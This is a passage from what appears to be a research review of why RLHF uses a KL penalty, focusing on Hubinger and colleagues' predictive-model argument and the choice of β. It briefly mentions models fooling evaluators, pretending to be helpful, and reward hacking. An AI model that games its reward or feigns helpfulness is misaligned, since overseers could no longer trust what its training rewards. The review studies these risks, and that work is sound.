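Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give one of the more developed safety arguments for a KL penalty. They view a pretrained language model as a predictor of text and think a predictor may be safer to use than an agent with its own goals. They hope that RLHF merely conditions the predictor, so that it predicts the kind of text that would satisfy the reward. The Bayesian interpretation of the penalized objective supports this hope. With no penalty, the Bayesian update is infinitely strong and the interpretation no longer holds.

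They add that many rewards make sense only up to a point. A model that maximizes an evaluator's confidence without limit may find responses that fool the evaluator, and a penalty discourages that.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify a value for the KL coefficient β, but one of their suggestions implies β = 1. They propose asking people how likely a response is to have the desired property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The optimal policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by the stated probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, this is exactly the Bayesian update. At β = 0.1, the stated probability is raised to the tenth power, so a response that people consider 90% likely to qualify gets only 39% of the weight of one they consider 99% likely to. Smaller values of β increasingly favour the responses evaluators are surest about, which Hubinger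 and colleagues want to avoid.

That value of β follows from what the reward means, not from a limit on harm, and it doesn't make the result safe. A model trained to be helpful might have learned to predict a helpful AI or an AI that only pretends to be helpful, and both would earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that an explicit penalty matters much in practice, because Gao's experiments found that early stopping had a similar effect on true reward.

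Other papers in this section state more ordinary purposes. Shen and colleagues say the KL term preserves general capabilities while training improves safety. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* lists stability, fluency and protection against reward hacking. Pandit and colleagues also mention reward hacking and stability. Han lists the coefficient of 0.02 next to the learning rate in the training settings and gives no reason for it there.

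Pandit's and Han's methods both set an explicit limit on harm, enforce it with a weight, and keep a separate KL penalty. The limit determines how strongly training discourages dangerous answers, but it is not used to set the KL coefficient, β.
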